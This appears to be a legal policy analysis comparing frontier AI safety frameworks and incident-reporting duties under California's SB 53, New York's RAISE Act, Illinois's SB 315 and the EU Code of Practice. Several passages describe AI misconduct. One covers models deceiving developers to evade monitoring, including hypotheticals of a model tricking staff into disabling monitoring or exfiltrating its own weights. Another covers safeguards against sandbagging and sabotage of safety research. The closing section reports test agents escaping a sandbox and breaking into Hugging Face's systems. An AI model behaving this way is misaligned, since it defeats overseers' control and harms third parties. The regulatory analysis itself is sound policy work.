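The first row shows that Anthropic uses its legal document as evidence that it is meeting its voluntary commitments. A company that has written a framework to comply with California law can cite the same text when asked about its Seoul commitments. Anthropic says it organises the page by subject rather than by commitment because its commitments overlap considerably.

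The mapping is useful as an index but too coarse for checking compliance. Anthropic links each group of practices to a whole set of commitments rather than to a specific clause. For instance, the page has no separate entry for the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. It lists the two frameworks together, so a reader would have to search both to find out which one, if either, contains that promise.

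A "No" in the table doesn't always indicate a gap. For example, the Seoul commitments call for robust protection of unreleased weights. Anthropic lists these commitments beside its compliance framework, which covers the protection of weights, but not beside its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic updates the page regularly and keeps archived editions for each half-year, so outsiders can at least check whether a practice has disappeared.

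Microsoft has made a similar connection in its public report under the G7 process, an entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The company explains how it defines and classifies risks, and refers to its Frontier Governance Framework for the risks of highly capable models.

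## What are the costs and benefits of a single document?

A developer can use one safety framework for both its legal duties and its voluntary aims, as Google, Microsoft and xAI do, or it can keep a compliance framework alongside a separate voluntary safety policy, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. It could also write a framework for each jurisdiction. The three designs could involve identical tests and safeguards, but they differ in which promises a state can enforce and how easily an outsider can find out what the developer has promised.

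### How an EU promise becomes enforceable in California

A developer can turn a voluntary European measure into a legal duty in California by copying a sentence from one document to another:

1. The Code calls for a measure, such as testing by independent evaluators. The Code of Practice is formally voluntary, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out, so a signatory that skips the measure mainly loses evidence that it complies with the AI Act.
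2. The developer writes in its framework that independent evaluators will test each new model for biological risk.
3. It publishes the document as its framework under SB 53.
4. SB 53 requires the developer to comply with that framework. The wording in Counsel Stack's copy of the law applies to the framework as a whole and makes no exception for promises that California never asked for.
5. The developer releases a model without the test, and the Attorney General can sue.

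The RAISE Act contains the same duty to comply, so the sentence becomes enforceable in New York too from January 2027.

Some promises will not become enforceable in this way. If a developer promises that outsiders will test for both biological risk and voter manipulation, California can probably enforce only the promise to test for biological risk, because manipulation isn't a catastrophic risk in itself.

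There is also a weaker effect in the other direction. A signatory of the Code commits to implementing its framework, so if it breaks a promise it added for California, the AI Office could count that against it.

### Passages labelled for the EU

OpenAI labels some passages of its compliance framework as applying to the EU. The framework provisions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no special rule for such labels, so a label helps only to the extent that it changes what the developer has promised.

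Limiting a commitment to one jurisdiction can affect what regulators elsewhere can enforce. OpenAI gives the board of its Irish company oversight of systemic risk "for EU purposes". If that board never reviews a model sold only in the United States, OpenAI has still kept its commitment, so California has nothing to enforce.

Another label, "subject to the EU AI Act", gives OpenAI less protection. It limits which models OpenAI promises to reassess when its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, but a model sold in both Paris and Los Angeles is still subject to the Act. If OpenAI failed to reassess such a model, California's Attorney General could argue that the company had broken a promise in its California framework about a model that Californians use. OpenAI could reply that it made the promise only to satisfy the EU, but the document's introduction presents the document as OpenAI's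 framework under SB 53 and excludes no passage.

The label probably limits when a promise applies, but it doesn't remove the promise from the California framework. A developer that wanted to keep its EU promises out of that framework would do better to put them in an annex and state that the annex is not part of its framework under any state law. It would then have to check that the rest of the document still covered all ten subjects that California and New York require.

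### One broken promise in three designs

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code promises, "Before we release a model that reaches a new biological risk tier, an independent evaluator will test it." In March 2027 the developer releases such a model without the test, because the evaluator was busy and a competitor was about to launch.

| Where the promise appears | California and New York | EU |
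|---|---|---|
| Single document for law and voluntary policy | The developer has broken its framework, and either attorney general can sue | Weaker evidence of compliance with the AI Act |
| Compliance framework, with a separate voluntary policy | Same as above | Same as above |
| Voluntary policy only | The developer has not broken its compliance framework | The Code's own rule on outside evaluators still applies |
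| EU framework only, with separate state frameworks | The developer has not broken its state frameworks | Weaker evidence of compliance with the AI Act |

Keeping two documents therefore protects the developer only if the legal one omits the promise. Writing a framework for each jurisdiction gives the developer the most control, because it can make the promise in Europe, where the Code calls for it, and write "where appropriate" in the state versions. Staff must then keep several accounts of the same tests consistent. Separate versions for California and New York would add little, since both laws list the same ten subjects. A developer that did divide its framework would most naturally write one version for the EU and one for the United States.

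The public would learn about the missing test from California's transparency report under any of these designs.

The developer might instead announce that it had followed its voluntary policy. If false, that claim could violate SB 53 even though the policy isn't the developer's legal framework. The law bans misleading statements about the developer's "management of catastrophic risk" as well as about its framework, according to the text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A false claim about biological testing falls under that ban no matter which document promised the testing, and a company that knew no evaluator had tested the model could hardly claim good faith.

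### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). At that time, the Preparedness Framework was still the document most likely to be OpenAI's framework under SB 53.

The model was the first that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that this rating required safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in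 this model. It conceded that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxy tests.

OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if it was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

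In Nolan's account, OpenAI disputed what the Preparedness Framework required, not whether SB 53 applied. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that loose wording in a voluntary policy becomes a liability once the policy is also a legal document.

But the arrangement also helped critics, because The Midas Project could check whether the model's safety report matched a published promise. Such outside scrutiny matters because SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions (*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, 2025).

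The same accusation would be harder to prove under the compliance framework that OpenAI published in May. OpenAI now promises "appropriate" mitigations and doesn't tie any cyber tier to particular safeguards against misalignment. A critic would have to show that OpenAI's safeguards were inappropriate, which takes a much more technical argument than showing that a required safeguard was missing.

### The case for separation

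Anthropic wants its voluntary policy to describe what it considers best practice, even where that differs from the law. In the policy, Anthropic says it prefers to focus on its most important measures against catastrophic risk and to address differing legal requirements in separate documents.

OpenAI's two definitions of severe harm show why it is hard to combine the two purposes. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI set this threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Its compliance framework uses 50 deaths and $1 billion. A single document would need both definitions, and staff would have to know which one applied to each decision.

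Keeping separate documents also lets a developer experiment. The roadmap in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes ambitious research projects on security. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund of GovAI, Anthropic makes clear that these goals are not hard commitments. Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is comparable. A court would have trouble deciding whether an effort was significant or a cost was comparable, so a cautious lawyer would probably strike such a promise from a legal document, even though it could improve safety.

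Legal penalties could also make a developer less candid about its own models. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic cited the resulting incentive not to make such declarations as one reason for revising the policy in February 2026. The prospect of a lawsuit would add to that incentive.

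### The case against separation

The GovAI post on *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the separation unnecessary, citing an earlier post for this view without repeating the reasoning. Other evidence in the two GovAI commentaries supports the conclusion.

Google has experimented within a single document. Version 3.1 introduced "tracked capability levels", which trigger assessment and proportionate safeguards when a model could cause significant harm, before it reaches the level associated with severe harm. One of the new levels covers a model with enough stealth and awareness of its situation to undermine human control. The post's author considers its definition vague, but the idea is new and Google didn't need a separate voluntary policy to try it. SB 53 leaves room for such revisions.

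The two kinds of document also draw on much of the same work. Williams and Freund observe that the information in Anthropic's voluntary Risk Reports appears broadly consistent with what companies must give California and the AI Office. When a company describes that work twice, the descriptions can diverge. Anthropic's documents diverged in February 2026, when its voluntary policy dropped radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations.

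Another objection to separate documents is that the law doesn't cover promises made only in a voluntary policy. When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their transparency practices as competition intensified. Two months later, it removed from its separate voluntary policy the commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Anthropic did so openly and explained why, and SB 53 would have allowed the same change in a single document. But no law required the explanation, and another developer might not offer one.

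Commercial pressure makes this a practical worry. The Midas Project argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that even a safety-minded company must behave like a profit maximiser to keep the resources it needs at the frontier. Americans for Responsible Innovation claims that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its commitments in the past two years. Both groups campaign for stricter rules. Williams and Freund take a milder view of Anthropic's change. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it won't fulfil.

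Whether a single document is better depends largely on whether the developer would keep its ambitious promises in it. The states could enforce any promises it kept, but if it would delete or blur them, separate documents at least give the public a clear statement by which to judge the company. Google's single document provides for outside involvement only "as needed", and xAI's lost its numerical release conditions, whereas Anthropic's voluntary policy sets out when it will seek outside review. These examples fit the worry that developers with a single document will weaken their promises, but the evidence is thin, and the companies differ in many other ways.

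The case for a separate voluntary policy seems fairly good for research goals and untested ideas. It is much weaker for a routine step such as outside testing before release, which a developer can describe precisely and control. Moving such a step into the voluntary policy gives the developer little extra freedom to experiment, and the main benefit to the developer is that it avoids being sued for skipping the step.

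### Which document governs a release?

An outsider knows where to look when there is a single document, even a poorly worded one, but having two can leave the answer unclear. OpenAI states in its compliance framework that it may deploy a model if the remaining risk is acceptable, then refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more on how it governs deployment. It describes the two documents as "together" setting out its practices. A release decision therefore seems to involve both, and the compliance framework has no rule for conflicts between them.

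The compliance framework is stricter in some cases, such as an attack that might kill a few hundred people. In those cases, OpenAI would have to apply the compliance framework and hold the model back until it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI could not defend itself in California by showing that it had followed the Preparedness Framework.

Suppose instead that the voluntary policy is stricter and requires a safeguard that the compliance framework doesn't mention. The developer can satisfy both by adding the safeguard. If it releases the model without it, it breaks a public promise but probably doesn't violate its compliance framework. An outsider who found the broken promise might reasonably think the developer had broken the law, and would need to read both documents closely to learn otherwise.

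A developer could prevent much of this confusion by stating which document takes priority, but it would have to place that rule carefully. If the developer promised in the compliance framework to follow whichever document was stricter, that sentence could make the whole voluntary policy enforceable. If it instead stated in the voluntary policy that the compliance framework prevails wherever it is stricter, readers would know which rule governed a release and the voluntary promises would stay voluntary. The developer could also state in each model's public report which document required each test and safeguard, so that critics would know whether a missing one was a matter for the Attorney General.

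## What is published and what goes only to regulators?

California, New York and Illinois require a large frontier developer to publish its framework, and the company may redact only what it has a legal reason to withhold. Under the Code, by contrast, a signatory gives its full framework to the AI Office and publishes a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Reports on individual models follow the same pattern. The states' transparency report is public, while the Code's much longer Model Report goes to the AI Office.

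Each default suits a different kind of checking. SB 53 relies heavily on outsiders to notice weak or broken promises. The EU has a specialist supervisor, so companies can share information that would help a thief or competitor if it were public. But confidential reports are useful only if someone qualified reads them. In July 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. Their statement appears with the Code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

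### When each audience gets the framework

Measure 1.4 of the Code requires a signatory to give the AI Office unredacted access to its framework within five business days of confirming it, that is, of completing the company's own approvals. The same deadline applies to every update. A signatory may confirm its first framework as late as two weeks before a model goes on the market, so the AI Office might have only about a week to read it before launch.

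Under SB 53, the developer must publish its framework "clearly and conspicuously" on its website. Suppose a company uses one document for both regimes and approves a material change on Monday 1 March 2027. It must give the AI Office the new version by 8 March, but has until 31 March to publish it and its reasons for the change under SB 53. If the change isn't material, SB 53 doesn't require publication, but the company must still send the update to the AI Office.

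In Europe, Measure 10.2 of the Code requires a signatory to publish a summarised version of its framework "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The measure sets no deadline and doesn't name anyone to decide what is necessary, so the signatory makes the first judgement. The signatory need not publish a summary if all its models are as safe as ones that have already been through the process.

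Publication would clearly be necessary if, for example, companies building on a model had to know which safeguards to keep on. It is harder to say whether the need for general public scrutiny also makes publication necessary. A signatory could argue that it doesn't, because the AI Office already has the full text. A critic could reply that outside experts often find flaws in a company's tests, and that under the Code's preamble, every measure should be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

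The answer matters little to a company that has to publish a framework for California anyway. It matters more to a signatory that no state law covers, such as a European company whose largest model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. That company could keep its entire framework confidential if it judged publication unnecessary and the AI Office didn't object.

### Redactions and the text behind them

SB 53 permits a redaction only if it is necessary for one of these purposes, listed in AGORA's copy of the law:

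- protecting the developer's trade secrets
- protecting the developer's cybersecurity
- protecting public safety
- protecting the national security of the United States
- complying with federal or state law

The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for redacting allows. A note might read, "We have removed two paragraphs on how we detect attempts to copy model weights, to protect our cybersecurity." The developer must also keep the redacted text for five years, though the law doesn't specify when the five years start.

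The Code's grounds for withholding material are looser. A signatory may omit material from its public summary to keep its safeguards effective or to protect "sensitive commercial information", which is probably a wider category than trade secrets. For instance, a planned release date is commercially sensitive but might not be a trade secret. The Code doesn't require the signatory to tell the public what it left out or why.

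A redaction under SB 53 is hard to challenge because the law gives California no express right to see the redacted text. The Attorney General could argue that a heavily redacted framework doesn't comply, but would struggle to show that a redaction was unnecessary without reading what was removed. To see it, the Attorney General would presumably have to use general investigative powers or seek the text during a lawsuit.

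New York originally planned to give officials more access. In December 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* described a duty to make unredacted versions of frameworks available to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. The March 2026 amendment rewrote much of the Act, and National Law Review's guide to the final law mentions permitted redactions and five-year retention but no such access. If the amendment removed that access, the new research centre at Binghamton that is due to help review frameworks may see only the redacted versions, unless New York's new office uses its power to make regulations to obtain more.

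Illinois's annual audit, which begins in 2028, provides a way to see what developers have redacted. The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, according to METR, but it may require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises, make no copies and sign a confidentiality agreement. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the supervising agency. It keeps the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. Both authorities may request access to that report, which need not include everything the auditor read.

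### Reports on individual models

The public can learn what a developer plans to do from its published framework, but a report on a particular model is closer to evidence of what the developer did.

| | States' transparency report | The Code's Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Main reader | The public | The AI Office |
| Timing | Before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified model | By the time the model goes on the market, with a possible delay of up to 15 business days |
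| Risk assessment | Summaries of the assessments and their results | Detailed reasons for accepting the risks, and all test results relevant to understanding them |
| Outside evaluators | The extent of their involvement | Their available reports, and why the signatory chose them or did without them |
| Safeguards | Other steps taken under the framework | All safety and security measures, and the limitations of the safety measures |
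| Future plans | Not required | Expected development of the model over the next six months |
| Redactions | On the same grounds as for the framework | Only if national security laws require them |

The states' report also includes practical information, such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Smaller frontier developers need to provide only this practical information. SB 53 lets a developer put all the required information in a system card, the report that companies commonly publish with a new model, instead of a separate document.

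A large developer could summarise a hacking test in one sentence of its public report: "The model solved 20% of the challenges, below our threshold." In the Model Report, the developer would have to explain how it ran and scored the test, what it did to draw out the model's full ability, and how the result compares with human performance where that comparison applies. The Model Report would also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from the test, and the AI Office may ask for more.

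The samples matter because a low score can have several causes. The model may lack the skill, it may have refused to try, or a software fault may have stopped it from using its tools. Someone reading the samples might notice a string of refusals and conclude that the score underestimated the model's ability. A member of the public who saw only the 20% figure couldn't tell which of these causes was behind it.

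Some of the Model Report would be valuable to competitors. Signatories must tell the AI Office about developments that materially change the risks, such as a new model design that needs much less computing power. The AI Office can also ask for a detailed description of the model's architecture and records of how the company made key decisions about risk. Signatories must keep the technical documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, twice as long as California requires for redacted text.

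The national security exception could keep some information from the AI Office. OpenAI notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. If an American developer tested its model on classified nuclear information, US law might prevent it from sending the results to the AI Office. The developer could also redact them from its California report.

A signatory may use the 15-day delay only if the AI Office considers it is acting in good faith. The signatory must still send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for accepting the risks and any news that changes the wider risk landscape. The full test results can therefore arrive three weeks after the public starts using the model. California has no such extension, so Californians may read a summary of the results before the AI Office receives them in full.

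Measure 10.2 also applies to Model Reports. If a public summary is necessary, it must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and of the safety and security measures. A system card written for the states will usually cover the results. To serve as the EU summary, it should also describe how the company protects the model from theft. The states require that description in the framework but don't list it for the transparency report.

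### Risks from models used inside the company

The states reverse their usual default when a company uses a model internally. A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public doesn't see it. An earlier version of California's bill would have made the developer publish these assessments. Legislators removed that requirement in response to opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025.

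California expects a summary every three months, but the developer may choose another reasonable schedule and notify the state in writing. In New York, guidance from the Department of Financial Services sets the deadline at 30 days after each calendar quarter ends, according to National Law Review. A developer needs the new office's agreement to use a different schedule. If reporting starts with the first quarter of 2027, the first New York summary will be due by 30 April.

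SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment", which leaves open what happens if a developer conducts none. If a developer's framework promised quarterly assessments, skipping one would break that promise, but a developer with a vaguer framework could have little to send.

Under its public framework, OpenAI assesses released models and, "in some cases", internal ones for the risk that a model gets around oversight. SB 53 also covers other risks, such as an employee misusing an internal model to help design a weapon. OpenAI may well assess that risk too, but the public can't tell from the summaries.

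California's Office of Emergency Services must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist can't obtain them with a records request. The Legislature justified the secrecy by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

National Law Review's guide doesn't mention an equivalent exemption in New York. The state's general Freedom of Information Law has exceptions for trade secrets and for records whose release could endanger someone's life or safety. These would probably protect the most sensitive parts of a summary, but an official might have to consider each request separately.

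The EU has no direct counterpart to these summaries. Signatories must describe in a Model Report how they use a model, including to develop or test other models, but they write these reports only for models they place on the market. California may therefore learn about a powerful research model months before the AI Office receives a report on it.

### Following one security measure

How a developer stores the keys that decrypt its model weights matters to an attacker as well as to a regulator, because a thief who copies encrypted weights can't use them without the keys.

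OpenAI tells the public that it encrypts its weights in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously and controls access through measures such as approval by more than one person. It doesn't mention the encryption keys. California could act if OpenAI left its weights unencrypted, because that would break the published framework. The state would have a weaker case if OpenAI encrypted the weights but stored the keys carelessly.

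The AI Office should receive much more than the public. The Code's encryption measure includes storing the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to protect them. A signatory's Model Report must describe how it stores the keys and, if it doesn't use a Trusted Platform Module, justify the alternative.

A state's access to the key arrangements depends on whether the developer included them in its public framework. If it included them and then redacted them, it must explain the redaction and keep the unredacted text for five years, so California's Attorney General would know the information existed and could try to get it. If it left them out, it has nothing to explain or retain under that rule. The Attorney General would have to request a document the company wrote for EU regulators, and SB 53 doesn't provide for such a request.

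A developer therefore has a reason to write in general terms from the start. OpenAI's published framework has no marked redactions, possibly because the company left sensitive details out when writing it. The redaction rules help outsiders only when a company writes down more than it is willing to publish.

### Can the public framework serve as the EU summary?

OpenAI uses its California framework as the public summary of a fuller EU framework, and the Code appears to allow this. Measure 10.2 doesn't set a length or a list of contents for the summary. A document that covers California's ten subjects will normally give the public at least as much information as the Code requires.

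The arrangement is easier to challenge under SB 53, which requires the company to publish its framework. An attorney general could argue that the fuller EU document contains the company's real protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and that the company should publish that document with any redactions marked and explained. The company could answer that the shorter document is complete, because California only requires the company to describe its approach to each subject. The company's reading seems stronger, provided that staff can follow the public version without relying on the EU document for important decisions.

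Outsiders can work out some of what a company leaves out of its public framework by comparing it with the Code's list of required contents. For example, the Code requires a framework to include estimates of when the company's models will pass the highest risk tier reached so far. OpenAI's public version has no such estimates and no tiers for harmful manipulation. If OpenAI is following the Code, the AI Office's version should have both, but outsiders can't confirm this or judge whether the estimates are sensible.

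Readers can still check whether the public framework covers all ten subjects and whether each new system card matches the framework's commitments. They can also follow changes, since OpenAI promises to publish a changelog with its reasons within 30 days of a material update.

Nobody outside the company and the AI Office can easily check that the public and EU versions agree. If the public version described the safeguards much more favorably, it could violate California's ban on materially misleading statements, but the Attorney General would probably need an insider to reveal the difference. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks if they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General, but it doesn't protect them if they give the fuller document to a newspaper. The Illinois auditor might also notice a discrepancy, although an audit of compliance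 with Illinois law won't necessarily require the EU version.

### What regulators may share with one another

California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". They must first strongly consider trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The provision doesn't mention summaries of internal-use risk or foreign regulators, and "state agencies" most naturally means California's own.

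New York appears more open to sharing than California. Its new office may send the quarterly risk assessments it receives to other government authorities, according to WRFA. California officials could therefore learn about a developer's internal models from New York, although SB 53 has no matching provision for sending California's summaries to New York.

The Code's preamble places information sent to the AI Office under Article 78 of the AI Act, the confidentiality provision. That article lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have a suitable confidentiality arrangement with it. It is unclear whether an agency of a US state could make one. Without one, a state that wanted a Model Report would have to get it from the developer.

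## Who must be told of an incident, and how soon?

California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents", and the EU requires reports of "serious incidents". Most of the states' categories apply only after someone is hurt or a catastrophe happens. The EU rules cover more kinds of harm, and the Code also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. If someone steals a model's weights and nobody is injured, a signatory of the Code should expect to report the theft to the AI Office within five days, but none of the three state laws requires a report.

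### Which events count

AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of these events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

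The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315 use the same definition.

Where the definition requires bodily injury, one injured person is enough. The amount of harm that the catastrophic risk category requires is less clear. If a terrorist used a model to make a virus that could have killed thousands but infected only a dozen people, the developer could argue that no catastrophe happened. An attorney general could reply that the risk was catastrophic and that it did cause harm.

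Both California and New York considered broader definitions of an incident. An analysis from the California Legislature lists an amendment to SB 53 that limited some categories to events that result in harm. In New York, the 2025 version of the RAISE Act covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The Act's examples included unauthorised access to weights and a critical failure of technical controls, and it did not require that anyone be injured. The March 2026 amendment replaced that definition with California's.

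In the EU, Article 3 of the AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's text of the Code sets deadlines for all these harms and for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. A cautious signatory would report stolen weights even if the theft caused none of the harms in Article 3 of the AI Act, because the Code expressly lists such theft and its preamble calls for reading every measure in light of its purpose. A signatory could still argue that a breach is reportable only if it causes one of those harms, because the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's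 definitions.

The EU definition covers many ordinary accidents. Suppose hospital software built on a frontier model recommends the wrong dose of a drug and a patient dies. A signatory would have to report the death if its model contributed to it, even indirectly. The states wouldn't require a report, because nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model, the model didn't deceive anyone, and one wrong dose isn't a catastrophic risk.

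The states' definition is broader in one respect. If a model tricks its developer into switching off a monitoring system and staff notice before any harm occurs, the developer may have to report it to the states. Under the Code, this would more likely count as a "near miss", which a signatory must consider in its risk assessments but need not report separately.

### When each clock starts

| Regime | Who receives the report | Deadline | What starts the clock |
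|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| RAISE Act | DIGIT | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough facts for a reasonable belief that it has |
| SB 315 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General | 72 hours | The developer learns enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
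| All three state laws | Police or another appropriate authority | 24 hours | The developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| The Code | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm or a breach of fundamental rights law | The signatory becomes aware that its model was involved |

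The triggers matter most when a company learns the facts gradually. Suppose engineers find on Monday that someone has copied a model's weights. On Wednesday, police tell the company that the thief probably used the model to kill someone. On Friday of the following week, a company committee formally concludes that a critical safety incident has occurred. In Illinois, the 72 hours would run from Wednesday rather than from the committee's decision, because by Wednesday the company had enough facts for a reasonable belief that such an incident had occurred.

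New York's law is less clear about when the 72 hours start. Under the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026), they run from determining that an incident occurred "or" from learning enough facts for a reasonable belief that one did, with no rule for choosing between the two. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* mentions only the determination. A company might therefore argue that it could wait for its committee to decide. That reading would make the reasonable-belief wording almost redundant, so it is safer to count from the earlier date.

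California does not define "discovering". The company in this example could argue that it discovered the incident only when the committee reached its conclusion, nine days after the call from the police. If that is right, the company could file in California up to 24 days after the call, rather than the 15 days it would have if discovery means learning the key facts.

The Code's deadlines start when a signatory learns that its model was involved in an incident, or suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that it was, so it can't wait for proof. Signatories must also look for incidents by reviewing sources such as police reports, news and social media, and by making it easy for users to report problems. The state laws let members of the public report incidents to the state, but don't specify where developers should look for them.

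The 24-hour disclosure goes to whichever authority can deal with the danger, which may be a police force rather than the office that oversees the law. The summary in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* could suggest that the same two Illinois offices receive both kinds of report. In California and New York, the ordinary reporting duty is "subject to" the 24-hour rule. A developer might conclude that a call to the police replaces the ordinary report, but the police have no duty under these laws to pass the information on, a problem the developer can avoid by filing both reports.

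### What the reports contain

California and New York ask for four things on their reporting forms: the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. Illinois requires the first three in the report and includes the internal-use question in its reporting system. In all three states, a developer that later learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to.

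A signatory's first report to the AI Office must describe the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model, and the evidence that the model was involved. It must also cover the signatory's response and any action the signatory recommends to the authorities. The signatory may record that it doesn't yet have some of this information.

The signatory must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days after that. The report must include a root cause analysis covering the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed. An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has repaired the harm, if possible, and has assessed and reduced the related systemic risks. The signatory must keep its records for at least five years.

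The public is unlikely to see any of these reports. California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports from their freedom of information laws, and New York and Illinois also exempt summaries of the risks posed by internal use. To encourage reporting, the Code's preamble states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### Stolen weights and a death

Suppose a thief copies the weights of a frontier model, removes its safeguards and uses it to prepare a poison that kills one person. The developer is large, operates in all three states and has signed the Code. At 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, it learns of the theft, the removal of the safeguards, the poison and the death, so every reporting period starts at that time.

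| Deadline | Report | If nobody is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 09:00 | Police or another appropriate authority, if the thief poses an imminent danger to others | No duty |
| Thursday 4 March, 09:00 | DIGIT in New York; the emergency management agency and Attorney General in Illinois | No duty |
| Saturday 6 March | AI Office, for the theft of the weights | Still due |
| Thursday 11 March | AI Office, for the death | No duty |
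| Tuesday 16 March | Office of Emergency Services in California | No duty |
| Every four weeks after the first EU report | Update to the AI Office, until the incident is resolved | Still due |
| 60 days after resolution | Final report to the AI Office | Still due |

The developer can cover the death in its report on the theft, so it doesn't need a separate initial report on 11 March. The serious incident commitment in the Code has no rule for a deadline that falls on a Saturday. EU legislation generally moves such deadlines to the next working day, but that rule may not apply to a voluntary code, so the developer would do better to file on Friday 5 March. Its first update would then be due by 2 April. If it resolved the incident on 12 April, the final report would be due by 11 June.

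A different use of the stolen model could shorten the EU deadline. If the thief had used it to permanently shut down a power grid, the developer would have had until Wednesday 3 March to tell the AI Office, a day before its reports to New York and Illinois were due.

If nobody is hurt, the theft is no longer a critical safety incident, so none of the state reporting duties in the table apply, even if the model could help the thief make a biological weapon. That includes the 24-hour rule, which covers only critical safety incidents that pose an imminent danger. A developer that learned a thief was about to use stolen weights to poison someone would therefore have no duty under these three laws to warn the police.

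The ordinary state duties would apply again if the theft caused even one injury, such as a broken arm. They could also apply without an injury if the model had copied out its own weights by deceiving its developer, because the deception category doesn't require harm. The developer would then have to consider whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

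In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

| Authority | Was a report due? | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Arguable | No public record of a report |
| New York and Illinois authorities | No, because their laws weren't yet in force | Not applicable |
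| AI Office | Probably, within five days | OpenAI briefed the Commission; no public confirmation of a formal report |

Under California law, the intrusion doesn't fit the three categories that require harm, because there is no indication that anyone was injured or that damage came near $1 billion. The remaining question is whether the agents deceived OpenAI. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, they reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw. Exploiting a flaw gets around a control but isn't obviously a "deceptive technique" against the developer. The case for deception would be stronger if the agents had also hidden their activity from OpenAI's monitoring. The exception for tests might not apply, because the benchmark measured hacking skill and doesn't seem to have been designed to make models deceive their developer.

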